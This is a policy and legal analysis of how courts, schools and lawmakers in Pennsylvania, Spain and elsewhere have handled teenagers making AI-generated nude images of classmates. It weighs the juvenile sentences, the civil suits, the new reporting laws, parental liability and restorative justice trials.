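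More than 100 students and parents came to the disposition hearing, the juvenile court's counterpart to sentencing, on March 25. Victims described the shock of having to pick out their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. One told the judge that the episode had "destroyed my innocence". Another was furious that one of the boys had shown "fake empathy" when girls confided in him, before anyone knew he had helped make the images. A third had needed trauma therapy before she could walk around her neighborhood. Many feared the pictures would turn up again years later.

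Both boys declined several chances to speak. Brown said that he had heard neither of them apologize or take responsibility, and that adults would probably be going to state prison for the same conduct. He put each boy on probation for six months and ordered 60 hours of community service, no contact with the victims and $12,000 in restitution for counseling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*.

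This was mild compared with the sexting cases. The Washington boy got 30 days of confinement for one picture of himself, though he had an earlier adjudication, and S.K. got electronic monitoring for a video of herself. Leniency towards 14-year-old boys is still defensible, and nothing in the case suggests a longer probation would have worked better. The Spanish court in the Almendralejo case also chose supervision.

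The restitution is harder to defend. Divided among 59 girls, $12,000 is about $200 each, or $400 if each boy owes the full sum. That pays for a few therapy sessions at most. Nobody at the hearing explained to the girls why the boys had done it. "I will never understand why they did this," one of them said. The boys had at least one reason to keep quiet, because a lawyer for at least ten of the victims had announced the day before that he expected to sue.

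Brown said the case could be expunged after two years if the boys stay out of trouble, which means 2028 at the earliest, when they will be about 18. Until then, they may have to disclose it on any application that asks about adjudications. The reported terms do not include sex offender registration. Expungement would clear the court's file, but a hundred people heard the case, and both boys are defendants in a federal lawsuit that may well continue after their juvenile records are expunged.

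### The tool maker, the platforms and the school

Only the boys had to answer in juvenile court. Prosecutors charged no company and referred to the tool only as an AI application. Its maker was probably better placed than anyone else to stop the boys early. If the software ran on the maker's servers, as most such products do, every picture the boys altered passed through those servers, while the school at first had only a rumor.

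The families are trying to hold the tool's maker liable through a civil suit. Thirteen girls and 18 parents are suing the school, the two boys, the boys' parents and "John Doe AI Companies 1-10", a placeholder for firms they cannot yet identify. They filed in federal court in June 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes the November 23 version of the complaint. The families allege that the companies had inadequate age checks and moderation and failed to report CSAM to the national clearing house. These claims are so far unproven, and the families made them without knowing which tool the boys used. They hope to learn that in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Victims who know the tool can name its maker from the start, as a New Jersey teenager did when she sued over the ClothOff app.

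The families' claims against the AI companies rely partly on a federal statute that lets victims of certain child exploitation offenses recover a fixed sum without proving their exact losses. The families put that sum at $150,000 from each defendant who broke the relevant criminal laws, while a girl's share of the restitution may be $200. To recover the larger amount from a company, she would have to show that the company itself violated those laws, which a careless company has not necessarily done.

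Instagram and TikTok carried ordinary photos, and no sensible rule would require them to stop a boy from looking at a classmate's holiday pictures. Discord carried the fakes. Police later got most of their evidence from Discord's records, but nobody has established whether the company could have recognized newly made images in a private room. Discord does not appear among the defendants in Bot Mutiny's summary, perhaps because of Section 230.

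Unlike the other defendants, the school has a known address and presumably insurance. Parents first sued it in a county court in November 2024. In the federal suit, the families claim negligence and a breach of Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money. A school is liable under Title IX for harassment between pupils if it knew of the harassment and responded with "deliberate indifference". The families allege that the school's 2023 investigation involved little more than questioning the accused boy. They say that staff questioned no other pupils, examined no devices and did not alert the parents of girls who might be depicted. Because the school is private, the families must also show that it took federal money, and they cite an internet subsidy and a pandemic loan.

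The school asked the court to dismiss an earlier version of the suit. Its main argument, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), is that law enforcement already knew. The tip had gone to the attorney general's office, which could have alerted local police, and the school says it reported its own findings to that office in December 2023. A spokesman for the office said in 2024 that its staff forward tips to police or schools and had forwarded this one. Both accounts can be true if the office forwarded the tip only to the school, in which case each may have assumed the other would act.

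That argument may defeat a claim that the school broke a legal duty, but it is a weaker defense of the school's judgment. The head was free to call the local police, and he had little reason to doubt the tip beyond a denial from the boy it named.

Schools elsewhere face similar claims. Two former pupils of a Utah high school sued their district in October 2026, alleging that officials did little while boys shared nude and fake pictures of them. They say the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026).

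### Pennsylvania's new laws

District Attorney Heather Adams brought no charges against the school's staff. Pennsylvania requires teachers to report suspected child abuse, but the state's definition of abuse excluded harm by one child to another, except for a list of offenses that did not include making or sharing CSAM. An employee who learned that a pupil was producing illegal images of dozens of classmates would therefore have had no duty under that law to tell anyone.

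Lawmakers dealt with the images first. The law that took effect in December 2024 made it a felony to possess or disseminate artificially generated CSAM, and a misdemeanor to send an artificial sexual depiction of a minor in order to harass, annoy or alarm. A 2025 law on digital forgery also made it a felony to use AI fakes to commit fraud or cause injury.

The reporting gap took longer to close. Adams asked the legislature to act when she announced the charges, but Governor Josh Shapiro did not sign House Bill 2474 until late October 2026, nearly two years later. The law requires teachers and other mandated reporters to tell ChildLine about all CSAM they become aware of, including material a minor produced, and the state's Department of Human Services must forward the reports to law enforcement, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing*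 (2026). It takes effect 90 days after signing, so schools have until late January 2027 to prepare, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026).

A clear duty to report should prevent the confusion of 2023, when the police heard nothing even though a tip line, a school and a hotline were all in place. Staff no longer have to decide whether a fake counts or whether the boy meant harm, but they will still have to judge rumors. The Lancaster tip contained no image, and a skeptical head of school could again take a boy's denial as a reason not to report.

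The broad wording also has a drawback. If the duty really covers all sexual images of minors, it includes a picture a girl took of herself and sent to her boyfriend. A counselor who hears about it would have to start a process that ends with the police, and pupils who know this may stop confiding in counselors. Pennsylvania could reduce this harm by telling prosecutors to close consensual cases quickly. Exempting those cases from the reporting duty would be simpler, but it would bring back some of the guesswork the law was meant to remove.

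### Outcomes in other school cases

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) covers two other Pennsylvania cases. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed the Thibodaux, Louisiana, case in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*. The Iowa details come from KDST's *AI Photo Case Involving Cascade High School Students Adjudicated in Juvenile Court*, and the Canadian details come from Global News' *2 Edmonton students accused of using AI to make sexually explicit images*.

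| Place | Young users | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Two boys, 14 at the time | About 240 counts each; they admitted 59 felonies, conspiracy and a misdemeanor | Adjudicated delinquent; six months' probation, 60 hours of service, $12,000 restitution |
| Council Rock, Pennsylvania | Two middle school boys, ages not public | Unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor | Adjudicated delinquent, according to victims' parents; the district later transferred both |
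| Radnor, Pennsylvania | One boy, 14 according to a victim's mother | Harassment (allegation) | None public |
| Thibodaux, Louisiana | Two boys, ages not public | 10 counts each of unlawfully disseminating AI-created images (allegations) | None public; the school expelled a 13-year-old victim, then readmitted her |
| Cascade, Iowa | Three minors, ages not public | 196 counts each, mostly felonies, according to a victim's parent | Juvenile court has decided the case; findings not public |
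| Edmonton, Alberta | Two boys aged 14 | Making and possessing child sexual exploitation material, and voyeurism (allegations, June 2026) | None public |

The number of counts depends heavily on how the prosecutor charges. In Iowa the prosecutor reportedly charged four offenses for each victim, which implies 49 victims. That is fewer than in Lancaster, where a similar method produced about 240 counts and the case ended in probation. The choice of statute probably matters more than the number of counts. The Council Rock boys faced a charge that appears to come from Pennsylvania's 2012 sexting law, while the Lancaster boys admitted to felonies under the main child pornography statute. The difference in scale (about a dozen girls in Council Rock and 59 in Lancaster) may justify the different charges, but prosecutors have no published rule for choosing between the two statutes.

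In Radnor and Council Rock, much depended on how thoroughly the police investigated. Council Rock officers obtained data from Snapchat that included images and led them to a second boy. Radnor parents said the police told them the department had not demanded data from the app or any social media company. The boy had deleted the app, and he admitted only to videos of girls dancing in bikinis. The girls had heard from other boys that the videos were far more explicit. Without images, the police settled on harassment. The Radnor boy may have done less than the boys in Council Rock, or the police may have had less proof.

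Schools made the earliest decisions, and those decisions varied just as much. In Edmonton, a teacher took pupils' complaints to the police. Administrators in Council Rock first met the accused boy and his father, and waited five days before calling the police, according to the victims' parents. Radnor officials contacted police the same day, but parents complained that the district wouldn't open a Title IX investigation itself and kept describing the matter as "off campus". An off-campus origin is a poor reason for doing nothing when the girls have to sit in class with the boy.

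The Thibodaux school had the worst outcome. Girls told a counselor about the pictures at about seven in the morning. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, but the boys were using Snapchat, where images disappear after viewing. The principal doubted that the pictures existed. That afternoon a boy was showing them on the school bus, and the 13-year-old attacked him. The district moved to expel her for 89 school days, and she was out of her school for more than ten weeks before the school board let her back. The authorities charged the first boy three weeks after the fight. The superintendent was right that people can be both victims and perpetrators, and the school did have to respond to a violent attack. But the adults had left her on a bus with the boy she had accused that morning, and they could have prevented the fight by seating him elsewhere.

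What happens to a young user depends on a series of separate decisions, from whether a teacher believes a rumor to how a judge views a 14-year-old. The people making these decisions rarely have to give reasons, so two boys who did the same thing can end up with very different records. A rule on when to report limits discretion only in the first decision. Charging guidelines would limit it in a later one, and they would have to cover cases in which the police never find the image.

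Six cases are also a poor guide to what usually happens. If 2% of American teenagers have faked a nude of someone else, as Thorn's surveys suggest, that is about 400,000 teenagers, and nearly all will have avoided both court and news coverage. Cases become public when there are dozens of victims, when parents hire lawyers or speak to reporters, or when the police announce charges, all of which happened in Lancaster. News reports would not include a boy who made one picture, apologized and lost his phone for a month, or a girl who told nobody about a fake picture of her.

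The reported cases therefore overstate how often police bring charges. In comparable sexting cases that had reached the police, officers made an arrest only about a third of the time. Court secrecy adds to the distortion by hiding outcomes more thoroughly than charges. In Iowa, the public learned from one parent roughly how many felony counts three teenagers faced, but does not know whether the court found against them.

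## The Almendralejo case in Spain

Despite court secrecy, the outcome of Spain's best-known case is known because a legal scholar obtained the juvenile court's judgment and published an analysis of it. The case arose in Almendralejo, a town of 30,000 people in the south-western region of Extremadura. Sánchez Benítez (2025), in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, reports that in August or September 2023 boys there used AI to make sexual images of 20 local girls aged 11 to 15. They took photos from the girls' social media profiles and altered them with at least two nudification tools, including ClothOff, which they had found through links on the messaging app Telegram.

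The boys shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. By the time parents found out, someone had also posted images on pornographic sites, according to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025). One girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* recounts that a mother told Reuters many of the girls had kept quiet because they were "afraid to tell and be blamed for it". Unlike S.K. in Maryland, who had sent the video herself, the Almendralejo girls feared blame without having sent anything.

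About 20 families complained to the police, who gave the prosecutor a 200-page file. At that stage it was unclear whether making the images was a crime, according to El Cronista's *Una fiscalía busca determinar si la creación de imágenes de desnudos*.

### The Badajoz judgment

On June 20, 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz found 15 boys responsible for 20 offences of degrading treatment and 20 of distributing child pornography, one of each for every girl. Some news reports described the second offence as creating child abuse material, but Sánchez Benítez, who worked from the judgment, describes it as distribution. The difference would matter to a boy who made an image but did not share it.

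Spain's criminal code made the second charge easier to prove than it would have been in the United States. Its definition of child pornography includes realistic images of a minor's sexual organs made for mainly sexual purposes, even if the images are artificial. A Spanish prosecutor therefore doesn't have to argue about whether a pose is lascivious or whether an invented body exempts the picture from the law. The Badajoz judgment was "of conformity", meaning that the defence accepted the charges and the proposed measure. As in Lancaster, the boys' admissions left the legal questions undecided.

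The judge gave all the boys a year of supervised probation, which had to include sex and relationships education, training in responsible use of technology, and work on equality and gender. Each boy was also to get help with the problems identified in the court technical team's report on him. The probation is twice as long as the one in Lancaster, and its terms are much more specific about what the boys must learn. No follow-up of the 15 boys seems to exist, so it is not known whether the probation worked.

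The court also ordered the boys to pay costs and returned their phones after a factory reset. The reset deleted the boys' own copies but not the images on other children's phones or on pornographic sites.

The judgment does not mention compensation, which surprised Sánchez Benítez. In Spanish juvenile cases, the prosecutor normally claims damages for the victim unless she waives them, brings the claim herself or reserves it for a civil court. He did not know whether the girls' families had waived compensation or planned to seek it elsewhere.

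### A fine for one boy and a warning for another

In November 2025 the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) announced a second punishment for one of the 15 boys, a €2,000 fine for sharing the images. Spanish media called the fine the first of its kind in Europe, according to Reuters' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025). The agency reduced it to €1,200 because the boy admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily.

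The agency relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A face is personal data, and anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as consent. The boy had no legal ground for attaching real girls' faces to naked bodies and sharing the pictures. This reasoning applies even though the bodies were invented.

Sánchez Benítez suspects that the fine broke the rule against punishing someone twice for the same thing. That rule applies when the person, the facts and the legal basis for punishment are all the same. The agency could answer that it was protecting the girls' control over their data, while the court was protecting their dignity and sexual integrity. That distinction is plausible in theory, but a teenager already on probation for sharing the same pictures would probably see the fine as a second punishment.

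A separate case involved a boy too young to be tried in any criminal court. On October 18, 2023, a friend sent a girl a screenshot to warn her that someone was circulating a fake nude of her on WhatsApp, made from a photo in her Instagram story. Her mother complained to the AEPD, which asked the phone company who held the number. It belonged to a parent, who said their 13-year-old son used it. In its *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento*, the agency found that the boy had broken the GDPR. It issued a formal warning instead of a fine, partly because a boy of 13 might not have fully understood that his conduct was unlawful, and sent the decision to his parent.

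The warning seems proportionate, but it came too late to teach him much. The agency opened the formal procedure only in April 2025, a year and a half after the complaint and more than a year after the parent told it who used the phone. A school or a social worker could have spoken to him within a week.

Neither decision concerned a company, although the GDPR was written with companies in mind. It allows fines of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A firm that turns photos of identifiable girls into nudes also processes their data, and would find it at least as hard as the boy to establish a legal ground for doing so. The agency could trace the boy through a phone number, but identifying an anonymous tool maker is much harder, and fining one is harder still.

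### Children under 14

The AEPD could deal with the 13-year-old because the GDPR, unlike Spanish criminal law, sets no minimum age for responsibility. Spain's juvenile responsibility law, Organic Law 5/2000, applies to people aged 14 to 17 (BOE, *Ley Orgánica de Responsabilidad Penal de los Menores*, 2000), so the 15 boys in the Badajoz judgment must have been that age at the time. Under Article 3, a younger child has no criminal responsibility. The prosecutor sends the relevant papers to the regional child protection authority, which assesses the child's situation and decides on appropriate measures.

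Countries differ widely on this, so the same picture can lead to a court in one place and a social worker in another.

| Place | Minimum age | Who deals with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14 | Child protection authority |
| South Korea | 14 | Family or juvenile court, which can order protective measures from age 10 |
| Canada | 12 | Youth court |
| England and Wales | 10 | Youth court |
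| Pennsylvania | 10 | Juvenile court |

Roughly half of American states set no minimum age. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main treaty on children's rights, has urged countries since 2019 to set the minimum at 14 or higher.

The age limit matters more for generated images than for most serious offences, because the tools are so easy to use. In South Korea, for example, the National Police Agency caught 682 suspects in sexual deepfake cases in 2024. Of these, 548 (80%) were aged 10 to 19, including 104 (15%) aged 10 to 13, who were too young to be charged.

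The figures, however, cover only people the police identified. A pupil who shares a fake in a class chat is easier to find than an adult who posts one anonymously, so teenagers probably make up a smaller share of all offenders than of those caught. Even so, a country that relies mainly on criminal law will miss many of the youngest people who make these images.

South Korea at least has an intermediate step, in which a judge can send a child of 10 to 13 to counselling or put the child on probation. In serious cases, the judge can place a 12-year-old in a juvenile institution. Spain's child protection system is mainly for children whose families neglect or mistreat them, and it may do little for a boy from an ordinary home who has humiliated a classmate. The girl also gets no finding that he did it. A criminal record at 13 would be a poor solution to either problem. A compulsory course for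 the boy and a meeting with the girl's family, if she wanted one, would address both more directly.

### When parents have to pay

Article 61.3 of the juvenile law makes parents jointly and severally liable with a child under 18 for the damage caused by the child's offence (quoted by Durany Pich in the law journal *InDret*). A victim can therefore collect the whole sum from the parents without first pursuing the child. If there are no parents to hold liable, liability passes first to guardians, then to foster carers, then to others looking after the child.

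The victim does not have to prove that the parents did anything wrong. Perona, a trade union lawyer, calls the liability joint and strict in the legal advice column *Responsabilidad paterna*. Before the 2000 law, parents were liable only as a fallback and only for their own fault, according to *La responsabilidad civil del menor derivada de ilícito penal*. A judge may now reduce the parents' share, but does not have to, if they did not encourage the child's conduct deliberately or through gross negligence. The article does not provide for releasing them altogether.

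If the boy is under 14, or the victim sues in a civil court, the Civil Code applies instead. It also makes parents liable for children in their care, unless they prove that they took all the care a good parent would. In principle, the parents of a 13-year-old therefore have a complete defence that the parents of a 14-year-old lack in juvenile court. In practice the difference is probably smaller, because Spanish courts have rarely accepted the defence. Yzquierdo Tolsada (2016), in *¿Por fin menores civilmente responsables?*, calls the idea that parents pay for their own fault a fallacy.

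The best argument for Article 61.3 is that victims need someone who can pay for costs such as therapy. Parents usually have an income and a known address, while a 15-year-old has little money and the tool maker may be untraceable. Pennsylvania has no such rule, and its parental liability statute caps what parents owe at $1,000 for each injured person and $2,500 in total for a continuous series of acts. To recover more, the Lancaster families, who are also suing the boys' parents, would have to prove that the parents were themselves at fault.

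The argument that liability encourages supervision is weaker. The prospect of a large bill might prompt some parents to monitor their children's phones more closely, but few will know the rule exists until they receive a lawyer's letter. The reduction clause also lessens the incentive, because it can benefit merely careless parents as well as those who did everything they reasonably could. A judge can still treat the careful family better, but the article does not require it.

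Strict liability also has little to do with how much control parents have over the tool. A parent cannot read a Telegram chat on a locked phone, and a boy whose phone is well supervised can use a friend's. The family pays anyway, and a judgment that a wealthy household can afford may ruin a poor one. The company that produced the image, and may have charged for it, is not among those the article makes answerable for the child.

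The rule is defensible as a guarantee that the girl gets paid, but much harder to defend as a judgment about who was to blame. It would be fairer if judges had to reduce the amount owed by parents who had taken reasonable precautions, and if those parents could realistically recover the money from the tool maker. The rule has had no visible effect in Almendralejo so far because the judgment awarded no damages.

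### Spain's bill on minors in digital environments

The Spanish government's bill to protect minors in digital environments has been before Congress since 2025. Sira Rego, the minister for youth and children, said the government was trying to put responsibility on the big platforms and not on families, according to Europa Press' *La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (2026). Article 61.3 puts responsibility on families, and none of the bill's provisions reported so far would change that.

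The bill would create a specific offence of distributing realistic AI-generated images or voice recordings of a person that are sexual or seriously degrading. Adults would face one to two years in prison, with at least 18 months if they made the material available to a large number of people online. Sánchez Benítez considers the offence unnecessary because the existing crime of degrading treatment covers the same conduct and has the same two-year maximum. The Badajoz judgment supports his view. The new offence might be harder to prove, since it requires an intention to damage the victim's moral integrity, and a boy can say he only meant to make his friends laugh. The main value of the new offence would be to make clear to people that sharing such images is a crime.

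The governing parties have added several amendments aimed at platforms:

- Children under 16 could not use social networks with harmful content. For networks the competition regulator had authorised, they would need a parent's permission.
- Using algorithms to amplify harmful material, including sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, would become a crime.
- Executives who knew of that effect and did nothing would be criminally liable, and so would those who ignored an order to remove illegal content.

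These measures would have done little for the girls in Almendralejo. The boys shared the pictures in WhatsApp groups, where algorithms did not determine who saw them. An age limit might have kept some of the girls' photos off social media, though not off other websites. A removal order could have helped get the copies taken down from pornographic sites, if a Spanish court could enforce it against the sites' operators. The reported provisions do not cover the tool maker, the main target of the European Union's ban on image generators without safeguards.

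Congress has yet to pass either of two relevant bills, and the youngest girl in the Almendralejo pictures, who was 11 in 2023, is now about 14. At the end of September 2026, the parliamentary panel drafting the final text of the first bill, on minors in digital environments, was due to continue its work "in the coming weeks", according to Europa Press' *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (2026). Once passed, that law will also need a regulation to put it into practice, according to Cuéllar del Rey's *¿Cuándo se aprobará en España la restricción de las redes sociales?* (2026). The second bill, which the government sent to Congress in July 2026, would reform the law on honour and personal image to cover deepfakes, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026). It could matter more to a girl seeking compensation, because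 it amends a civil law.

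## Restorative justice trials with young offenders

Some victims want an explanation at least as much as money. The Lancaster girls never heard one from the boys who faked the pictures. They could have asked for one in a restorative conference, a facilitated meeting in which an offender, the person he harmed and their supporters agree on how he should repair the harm. Prosecutors can offer a conference in place of charges, and judges can add one to a sentence.

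Researchers have tested restorative justice conferences in randomised trials, so the evidence on them is better than the evidence on sexting education. But most of the young people in those trials had committed theft, burglary or assault, and most of the evidence on sexual offences comes from case files and small programmes.

### How a conference works

Make-it-Right, a programme that the San Francisco District Attorney began in 2013 for teenagers facing felony charges, has one of the most thorough procedures. *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) describes its steps.

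The prosecutor referred a case to an outside organisation, Community Works, only after deciding that there was enough evidence to charge the teenager. Checking the evidence first protects young people against whom the state could prove nothing, such as the girls whom a Pennsylvania district attorney tried to push into a programme about sexting.

A coordinator then met the teenager and his family to find out whether he accepted responsibility. A conference cannot settle disputed facts, so a boy who denies making a picture needs a court. The coordinator also had to feel confident about letting him meet the victim. If she did not, or if he or his parents declined, the case went back to the prosecutor, who never learned the reason. The victim also had to agree to the process but did not have to attend.

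Preparation took longer than the conference. The coordinator spent about five hours with the teenager, usually over three or four meetings, and another two to three hours with the victim and the teenager's family. Each participant had another hour of preparation the day before the conference. The teenager also wrote a letter of apology explaining what he would do differently and how he meant to make amends.

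The conference lasted about two hours and opened with the teenager reading his letter aloud. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar model, in which participants sit in a circle, the offender describes what he did, the victim and the others describe the harm, and the group discusses how to repair it. In Make-it-Right, a victim who stayed away could send a statement, and a surrogate took her place, usually a relative, a close friend or someone who had been the victim of a similar crime.

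The group then drew up a plan, which everyone signed. It could include restitution, community service, tutoring, counselling and household chores. A second organisation met the teenager every week to check his progress. Teenagers who completed their plans took six months on average, and the prosecutor never filed charges against them. If the group could not agree on a plan, or the teenager did not carry it out, he faced prosecution.

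Conferences draw heavily on the work of the criminologist John Braithwaite, who argued in 1989 that a community can shame an offender either by condemning what he did and then taking him back, or by branding him a bad person, which he may come to believe. Careful preparation is meant to produce the first kind of shame. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people*, warn that harassment or aggressive questioning at a conference can make an offender defiant, and defiant offenders tend to reoffend more.

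### The Make-it-Right trial

The programme took 13- to 17-year-olds facing charges for medium-severity felonies such as burglary, car theft and assault. It excluded anyone who had used a weapon, caused significant injuries, belonged to a gang or was already on probation or in detention. Teenagers with earlier arrests could take part unless those arrests were for the most serious offences.

Between October 2013 and May 2019, the District Attorney's office randomly assigned 99 eligible teenagers to Make-it-Right and 44 to ordinary prosecution. Of the 99, 80 enrolled and about 53 completed the programme. The 19 who did not enrol mostly would not accept responsibility, or they or their parents declined, and no victim blocked a case.

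Within six months, police had rearrested 24% of the teenagers assigned to Make-it-Right and 43% of those assigned to prosecution, according to California Policy Lab's *San Francisco Juvenile Restorative Justice Program Reduces Probability of Rearrest*. The 24% covers all 99 teenagers assigned to the programme, including those who never enrolled, so the lower rate does not come from counting only the cooperative ones. The gap was 18 percentage points after one year, 15 after three years and 27 after four, when police had rearrested 83% of the prosecuted group. The researchers could follow fewer teenagers for the full four years, which probably explains the late jump better than a growing programme effect does.

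The sample is small. The six-month result compares about 24 teenagers out of 99 with 19 out of 44, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 35 percentage points. At one year, the result is not quite statistically significant on the researchers' stricter test (p = 0.063). In their *Supplement to "Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?"* (2024), Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog argue that common concerns about small experiments do not apply to theirs. Their checks make a chance result less likely, but the true effect is probably below 19 points, because a small trial tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. In their review, Skinner and colleagues rated an earlier version of the study at high risk of bias.

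The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the conference, because teenagers in the programme avoided felony prosecution and saw a caseworker every week for months, and either of these could have kept them out of trouble. Other studies have found that diversion alone reduces reoffending. Among those who completed Make-it-Right, rearrest rates were similar whether the real victim or a surrogate had attended. The trial did not assign surrogates at random, so this is only weak evidence that meeting the actual victim may matter less for later behaviour than supporters of conferences assume.

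The trial's results are hard to apply to fake nudes, more because of who took part than because of the statistics. None of the 143 teenagers was charged with a sexual offence. The victims were 35 years old on average, so few can have been classmates of the offender.

### Why the pooled results differ

The results from San Francisco are better than most. Three earlier reviews and the recent one by Skinner and colleagues have pooled the evidence on reoffending. Livingstone, Macdonald and Carr (2013), in *Restorative justice conferencing for reducing recidivism in young offenders*, reviewed trials for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical and social research. Strang and colleagues reviewed trials for the Campbell Collaboration, Cochrane's counterpart in social policy. Wilson, Olaghere and Kimbrell (2017), in *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice*, covered more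 kinds of programme, including restitution schemes and courts run by teenagers.

| Review | Evidence | Effect on reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Livingstone and colleagues | 4 trials, 1,447 young offenders | No difference in rearrest (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.71) |
| Strang and colleagues | 10 randomised trials, 1,879 offenders, adults included | 0.16 standard deviations less (0.06 to 0.25) |
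| Wilson and colleagues | 60 studies of young people | 0.23 standard deviations less overall, but 0.11 in the 19 randomised comparisons (−0.06 to 0.27) |
| Skinner and colleagues | 17 evaluations that counted everyone due to take part, ages 10 to 25 | 12% less, with low confidence |

A 12% reduction is modest. If 40 in every 100 young offenders would otherwise reoffend, about 35 still would. Skinner and colleagues found a slightly larger reduction, 15%, in evaluations of young people who had gone through a programme. The 12% figure is the safer estimate, because young people who go through with a programme are probably more cooperative to begin with.

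The reviews' findings differ partly because they cover different people. Strang and colleagues included only trials in which the offender and the victim had both agreed, before randomisation, to meet. Those trials measure the effect of offering a conference to willing people. In Make-it-Right, teenagers were randomised before anyone found out whether they were willing, which is closer to the choice a prosecutor faces. Six of Strang's ten trials involved only adults, some of them London burglars and robbers with long records, and the average effect in the trials with juveniles was slightly smaller.

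The results also depend on what conferences are compared with. In an Indianapolis trial, first-time offenders aged about 12 went to either a conference or one of 23 other diversion programmes. Conferences reduced reoffending during the first year, but the advantage then faded. Most evaluations instead compare conferences with prosecution, which can itself make reoffending more likely. Skinner and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows whether a conference works better than diverting a young person and taking no further action.

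Wilson and colleagues found their largest effect, 0.62 standard deviations, for police cautions and similar diversion, but it came from only four studies, mostly of low-risk first offenders. Still, a formal caution might work as well as a restorative conference at stopping a boy who made one picture from making another, though it would do much less for the girl in the picture.

Programmes also differ in quality. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, police officers ran conferences that lasted 43 minutes on average, and only 42% of the young people took part. The researchers found no reduction in reoffending after a year. When Wilson and colleagues compared the elements of different programmes, only preparatory meetings were associated with better results. Skinner and colleagues scored programmes from 0 to 9 on features such as preparation, supporters and the victim's presence. In the evaluations that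 counted everyone due to take part, each extra point was associated with 7.4% lower odds of reoffending. Organisers who prepare well may also do other things well, so preparation may not explain all of the difference. Still, a school that wants similar results should expect to spend many hours on each case, far more than a quick apology in the principal's office would take.

Conferences may also increase reoffending among some young people. Two trials in Canberra used them instead of court for young offenders. Violent offenders reoffended less after a conference, while property offenders reoffended more, although the increase was not statistically significant. Strang and colleagues suspect that the increase came from a sharp rise in offending among Aboriginal participants. That is a reason to be careful about using a single format in every community, especially as Skinner and colleagues found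 that the evidence comes mostly from white boys in the United States and Australia.

Victims' reactions are more consistently favourable. In the ten trials that Strang and colleagues reviewed, victims in the conference group were more satisfied with how the authorities had handled their cases. Some of that difference may be because victims in the other group were disappointed that they had agreed to meet the offender but did not get to. Wilson and colleagues found that victims also thought the process fairer and were more willing to forgive, but their emotional wellbeing did not consistently improve. The best reason to offer conferences is therefore that many victims value them, while a small reduction in reoffending is likely but less certain.

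### Conferences for sexual offences

South Australia's records are valuable because few places use conferences for sexual offences. A team led by the criminologist Kathleen Daly examined 385 cases there of young people accused of sexual offences, covering six and a half years from 1995. *Setting the record straight and a call for radical change* (Daly, 2008) compares the 226 cases that went to court with the 118 that went to a conference. The other 41 ended in formal cautions.

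| | Court | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 226 | 118 |
| Offence proved | 115 (51%), counting sexual offences only | 111 (94%) |
| Median time from police report to outcome | 6 months | 3 months |
| Age of most victims | Under 12 | Under 8 |

Another 100 of the court cases ended with the charges withdrawn or dismissed, eight with a finding on a non-sexual offence, and three with an acquittal at trial.

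The gap between 51% in court and 94% in conferences mostly reflects which cases went to conferences. Young people went to a conference only after admitting the offence, so proof was rarely in doubt. The court cases also tended to involve older offenders, more serious charges and victims outside the family. These differences do not undermine Daly's more limited argument that victims do better when an offender admits the offence early, and that the prospect of a conference may encourage him to do so. She thinks the threat of registration and lifelong stigma pushes suspects towards denial. If she is right, threatening teenage boys with the sex offender register will lead to fewer confessions, and fewer victims will get an explanation.

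Daly was replying to Annie Cossins, a legal scholar who had argued that there was too little evidence to prefer conferences to court for victims of sexual assault. Cossins favoured specialist courts and better protection for witnesses. Daly could not settle that dispute because the files did not record how victims felt or whether an apology was sincere. In a smaller study of 14 sexual and family violence cases in the state, conferences let victims tell their stories and required offenders to take responsibility. But some victims were at a disadvantage against the offender and the people speaking for him.

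Arizona's RESTORE programme used conferences for sexual offences by adults. Prosecutors in Pima County referred the cases, both sides had to agree, and staff supervised the offender's plan for a year after the meeting. Koss (2014) evaluated 22 cases in *The RESTORE Program of Restorative Justice for Sex Crimes*. Most participants were satisfied and felt safe, and most offenders completed their plans. These results show that a careful programme can hold such meetings without obvious harm. The evaluation had no comparison group, however, so it cannot show whether victims did better than they would have in court. The programme also screened out repeat sexual offenders and included only victims who chose to take part.

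The closest parallel to a school case comes from the dentistry faculty at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. In December 2014, it emerged that members of a private Facebook group of 13 male students had made sexualised posts about women in the fourth-year class, including a poll about named classmates. The university suspended the men from clinical work and began a restorative process that lasted about five months. According to the facilitators' report by Llewellyn, MacIsaac and MacKay (2015), 29 students took part, including 12 of the 13 men. The men attended workshops and meetings about the harm they had caused, and the process covered the culture of the faculty as well as the posts.

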